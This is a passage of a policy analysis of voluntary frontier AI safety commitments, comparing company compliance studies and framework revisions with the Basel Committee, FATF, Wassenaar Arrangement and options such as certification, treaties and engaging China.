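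The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks on the three indicators.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement that counted as sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores measure public evidence of companies' conduct more than the conduct itself. A company that kept its excellent security secret would have scored zero for it. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since the companies may have planned some of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, aimed at the companies they suit, and public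 reports on how each company has met them.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to study because they required companies to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors, even if a young industry was bound to do badly against standards from much older ones.

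No company in the study scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise or has decided that a risk is acceptable. The study scored what companies promised, not what they did, and several have since rewritten their frameworks.

The newest study of those rewrites, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published in September, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a tightening, the frameworks became stricter about as often as they became looser, although a minor addition does not make up for losing an important commitment.

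Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about the changes from the companies' own explanations. For 64% of material changes, the explanation failed a strict standard, which required it to identify both the change and its direction. Even under a lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general kind of commitment affected, 30% failed. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them: 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment failed the strict standard, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated one danger threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

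These percentages should be read with some caution because AI models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. Results from other models given a sample mostly matched the original coding, but often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

The finding matters to regulators because California and the EU now rely on these documents. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change within 30 days, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company could satisfy either requirement with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since a company could mark up the old text. Anthropic already does so for most revisions, but it did not for its largest one.

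The Future of Life Institute's July index of the companies' wider safety practices gave no company an overall grade above C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Whether an audit would be enough

A voluntary code can include outside checks, which is the best reply to the complaint about checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at the leading companies. A company could agree to an audit by contract, without a new law, and customers or insurers could insist on one.

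The usefulness of an audit depends on the standard it applies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the labs write their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for evaluating them. An auditor might confirm that a company followed a framework that allows almost anything, and the company could revise that framework before the next audit. Audits would work better with a code that companies cannot rewrite alone, such as the EU's, and with auditors who are free to publish bad results.

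### Staying out, settling for less and putting off laws

A voluntary code does not bind companies or governments that refuse to join. Meta did not sign the EU code, and the United States did not sign the Paris text. Treaties have the same problem, because a state can decline to ratify one. A code at least lets those willing to join start without waiting for the others. But this advantage matters less for AI than for many other subjects, because a single company can publish the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download.

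Another objection is that voluntary codes contain only what everyone will accept. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with international agreements may only mean that governments promised what they would have done anyway. The loosely worded Hiroshima code fits this pattern well, but the EU code does not, although it is also voluntary. Independent experts wrote the EU code, no single government or company could veto a sentence, and companies had a legal reason to want exact instructions. This suggests that vagueness comes mainly from needing unanimous consent. The G7 could keep its general code and let a smaller group of willing members write a precise annex.

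Governments may also point to a code instead of passing a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. So far, though, the governments most involved in codes have not used them to avoid legislation. The EU passed the AI Act after endorsing the Hiroshima code. Japan, which did most to promote the code, outlined penalties after companies failed to answer its inquiries. The US federal government fits the objection better, but it opposes binding rules for other reasons and would probably have no frontier safety statute even if the G7 had never written a code.

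### Basel: informal rules with bank supervisors behind them

Banking has the best-known example of a non-binding international standard that changed national law. A bank needs capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. Holding less capital increases a bank's profits in good years but makes it more likely to fail in bad ones. A country that lets its banks hold less can give them an advantage over foreign competitors, much as weak AI rules might help a country's AI developers.

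Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee in 1974, and its members now come from 27 jurisdictions. Under its *Charter*, the Committee decides by consensus and its decisions have no legal force. But members commit to putting the standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to letting the Committee review the result. National supervisors, who already have power over banks, then enforce the rules.

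The basic standard requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-adjusted assets. Large banks may use their own models to adjust for risk, which tempts them to make their loans look safe. The last part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, therefore added an "output floor", which prevents a bank's own figure from falling below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. Suppose the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

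AI developers are in a similar position to banks before the floor, because under the EU code they set their own risk tiers and judge their own models against them. An equivalent floor would limit how far a developer's assessment could depart from a common test, but no such test exists yet.

According to NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50*, some jurisdictions objected that the Committee's reviews were too mechanical, and reviewers found that parts of the standards were ambiguous. Still, *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that the reviews identified 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III and that authorities had since addressed most of them. By October 2025, the output floor was in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee (2025).

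The Basel Committee has no way to compel the United States to follow its standards, and other members are reluctant to stay strict when the largest does not. In March 2026, US banking agencies withdrew their 2023 proposal for applying the final Basel III rules and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the American rejection of the output floor has left the EU with difficult decisions. The EU also plans permanent changes to its rules on trading risk so that its banks can compete on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

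Basel is also slow. Governments agreed on the final part of Basel III in December 2017, and the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Developers released several generations of frontier models in that time.

### The Financial Action Task Force: inspections and a public list

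G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. Under its 40 recommendations, which are not a treaty, countries should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Experts from other countries and international bodies visit each member and assess both its laws and how well they work. The FATF then publishes their report.

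If the weaknesses are serious, the FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" with a plan for fixing them. Countries with the worst problems go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. The FATF cannot fine anyone. The pressure comes from banks elsewhere, which must by law manage the risk of money laundering and check payments from a listed country more carefully. These checks make business there slower and more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

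South Africa, for example, changed its laws in December 2022 to try to stay off the grey list, but the FATF listed it two months later. The FATF removed it in October 2025, after the country had spent more than two years on its action plan. In 2022, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012. It found much weaker results when it assessed whether those laws worked in practice, so the listing system has been better at changing laws than at stopping criminals.

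The FATF also has less power over large countries. In 2016 its reviewers judged the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but the country has never been on the grey list. An AI list with the same weakness would put pressure on countries with few frontier developers but not on the two that have nearly all of them.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement: a shared list and little else

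Since 1996 more than 40 countries have used the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members agree by consensus on lists of items to control, and they exchange some information about sales. Each government then decides whether to license an export, and other members cannot veto it. The arrangement has no equivalent of the FATF's inspections or public list.

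In 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers warned that the wording could require licences for sharing ordinary information about software flaws. The EU adopted the control anyway, but the United States delayed it despite having agreed to the text. Members added exemptions in 2017, and the American version took effect only in 2022. A frontier AI code could easily have the same problem, because a description of dangerous cyber abilities may also cover the work of people who fix software.

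Members found it harder to reach consensus on new controls after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. So in 2024 the United States and several allies adopted matching national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States then eased its licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules.

Wassenaar has still been useful because companies in many countries work from much the same control lists, and the EU copies those lists into its binding export law. A weak forum can give governments common definitions even when it cannot get them to act together. Frontier AI does not yet have definitions as exact as Wassenaar's.

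### What frontier AI would need

| | Basel | FATF | Wassenaar | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Numerical capital ratios | 40 recommendations and a method for assessing them | Detailed technical lists | General actions |
| Outside review | Published reviews of national rules | Visits and published reports | No comparable review | The OECD checks that reports are complete |
| Enforcement | Bank supervisors | National authorities | Export licensing offices | None |
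| Cost of falling short | Criticism, and less trust from foreign supervisors | Grey-listing and costlier business with foreign banks | Complaints from other members | Possible removal from the OECD's list |

Basel and the FATF both rely on exact standards, outside reviews and national authorities that can compel companies. Countries on the FATF's list also face financial consequences without any government having to punish them, because private banks react to the list. This is probably why the FATF can influence countries that would ignore criticism alone.

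AI regulation has only some of this. The EU can compel developers, California can enforce a few duties, and Japan plans to. The testing network has begun comparing methods, but regulators are far from having an AI version of the capital ratio used for banks. Nobody reviews whether governments supervise developers properly.

Such a review would be feasible. The World Internet Conference's November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers stress that their work is not a ranking, and they made no on-site inspections. A stronger version might send British and Japanese experts to Brussels to check whether the AI Office can tell a good model report from a bad one, and publish their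 findings.

Giving buyers of AI models a reason to avoid badly supervised developers is harder. Banks react to the grey list because they could face penalties for handling dirty money, but a hospital that buys a model from a badly supervised developer usually faces no such risk. Governments could change this by refusing to buy models whose developers had not passed an outside assessment. They could also ask insurers or cloud companies to treat those models as riskier, but this would work only if the assessment were rigorous.

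### Alternatives to a code

The EU could try to spread its rules through its market. The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for what happens when companies meet EU standards to reach European customers, then find it easier to follow them everywhere. The effect is strongest when making a separate product for Europe would be expensive. This applies to safety testing, since a developer has little reason to test the same model twice, but not to release decisions, since a company can offer a model in New York and withhold it in Paris. The EU's retreat on bank rules also suggests that it may relax its standards if it thinks American companies are gaining an advantage.

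In 2023 Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and colleagues made a more demanding proposal, for an international body to certify countries that enforce minimum AI standards. Members would refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Aviation offers a partial precedent. In 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's safety oversight was inadequate, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

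Certification would add the penalty for non-compliance that AI codes lack. But it would be harder to enforce than in aviation, where an inspector can see a plane land, because a model can cross a border as a file and end up inside a product without the buyer's knowledge. Banning uncertified AI might also start a trade war. The hardest problem is political, because the system would have little effect unless its members were willing to refuse certification to the United States or China. Members might do better to start with a narrow use, such as AI in power networks, where operators already have to know what they install.

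A treaty would place the strongest obligations on governments, but it could take years and lock in definitions that quickly become outdated. Negotiators can reduce the second problem by putting the details in a part of the treaty that is easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without a new ratification. An AI treaty could similarly require dangerous-capability tests and let an expert body choose them. The United States would still have to accept the treaty, which looks very unlikely under President Trump.

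A deal between the United States and China could cover nearly every frontier developer and build on the incident channel that Washington has already announced. But each side would worry about the other cheating, because outsiders cannot easily see what a lab is training. Although the EU and Japan would be outside the talks, they could influence the deal by preparing definitions and tests for the two governments to adopt. That is one of the better reasons to keep working on a code during the talks.

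### A G7 code without China

Chinese developers publish some of the world's strongest open-weight models, so a G7 code cannot keep a dangerous ability away from criminals for good. Like the American review framework, it can only give defenders a head start.

China's absence also makes companies inside the G7 less willing to restrain themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one lab lowers its standards, the market encourages others to follow. Some American companies have already written exceptions into their safety pledges that depend on what competitors do, and the release of a strong Chinese model would give them a reason to use those exceptions. A G7 code would be more durable if it separated measures that a rival's release can make pointless from those that stay useful anyway. Withholding a capability achieves little once it is freely available elsewhere,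 but companies would still benefit from reporting incidents and preventing their own models from escaping.

The G7 can do a good deal about Chinese models without Chinese cooperation. Its members' institutes can download and test an open Chinese model without permission, which they cannot do with a closed American one. They could publish the results in a common format and advise companies on safeguards before those companies install the model. Cloud companies in G7 countries could monitor the open models they host for misuse. These measures would not stop a criminal who runs a copy on private hardware.

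Chinese developers have shown some interest in safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists commitments that China's AI Industry Alliance issued in 2024. But the Future of Life Institute found that the grades of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflected Chinese regulation, and it criticised relying entirely on the government's guidance as "complete passivity". If the finding is right, getting DeepSeek to sign a foreign code would matter less than getting the Chinese government to adopt similar rules.

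Experts in China and the West already agree on much of what those rules might contain. Researchers from two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report, and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among the contributors. The report calls for comparable safety evaluations, ways to check whether companies keep their commitments, and joint responses to incidents. These proposals are close to the aims of the Paris text. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where agreement would be much harder.

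China has joined Western-led standards bodies before. It joined the FATF in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, long after others had written the first rules. Chinese banks had a strong reason to want membership because they needed foreign regulators and banks to trust them. An open-weight developer has less need for such trust, since anyone abroad can download its model without asking a regulator. A G7 standard could have some influence if the developer wants to sell hosted services to European or Japanese companies, because it would then need more trust.

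A G7 label may put off the Chinese government, but the useful parts of a code do not need that label. Members could offer their test methods and incident form to any country, and the OECD could open its questionnaire to Chinese companies, which its eligibility rules currently exclude. Some companies would probably decline, but those that took part would answer the same questions as their American competitors.
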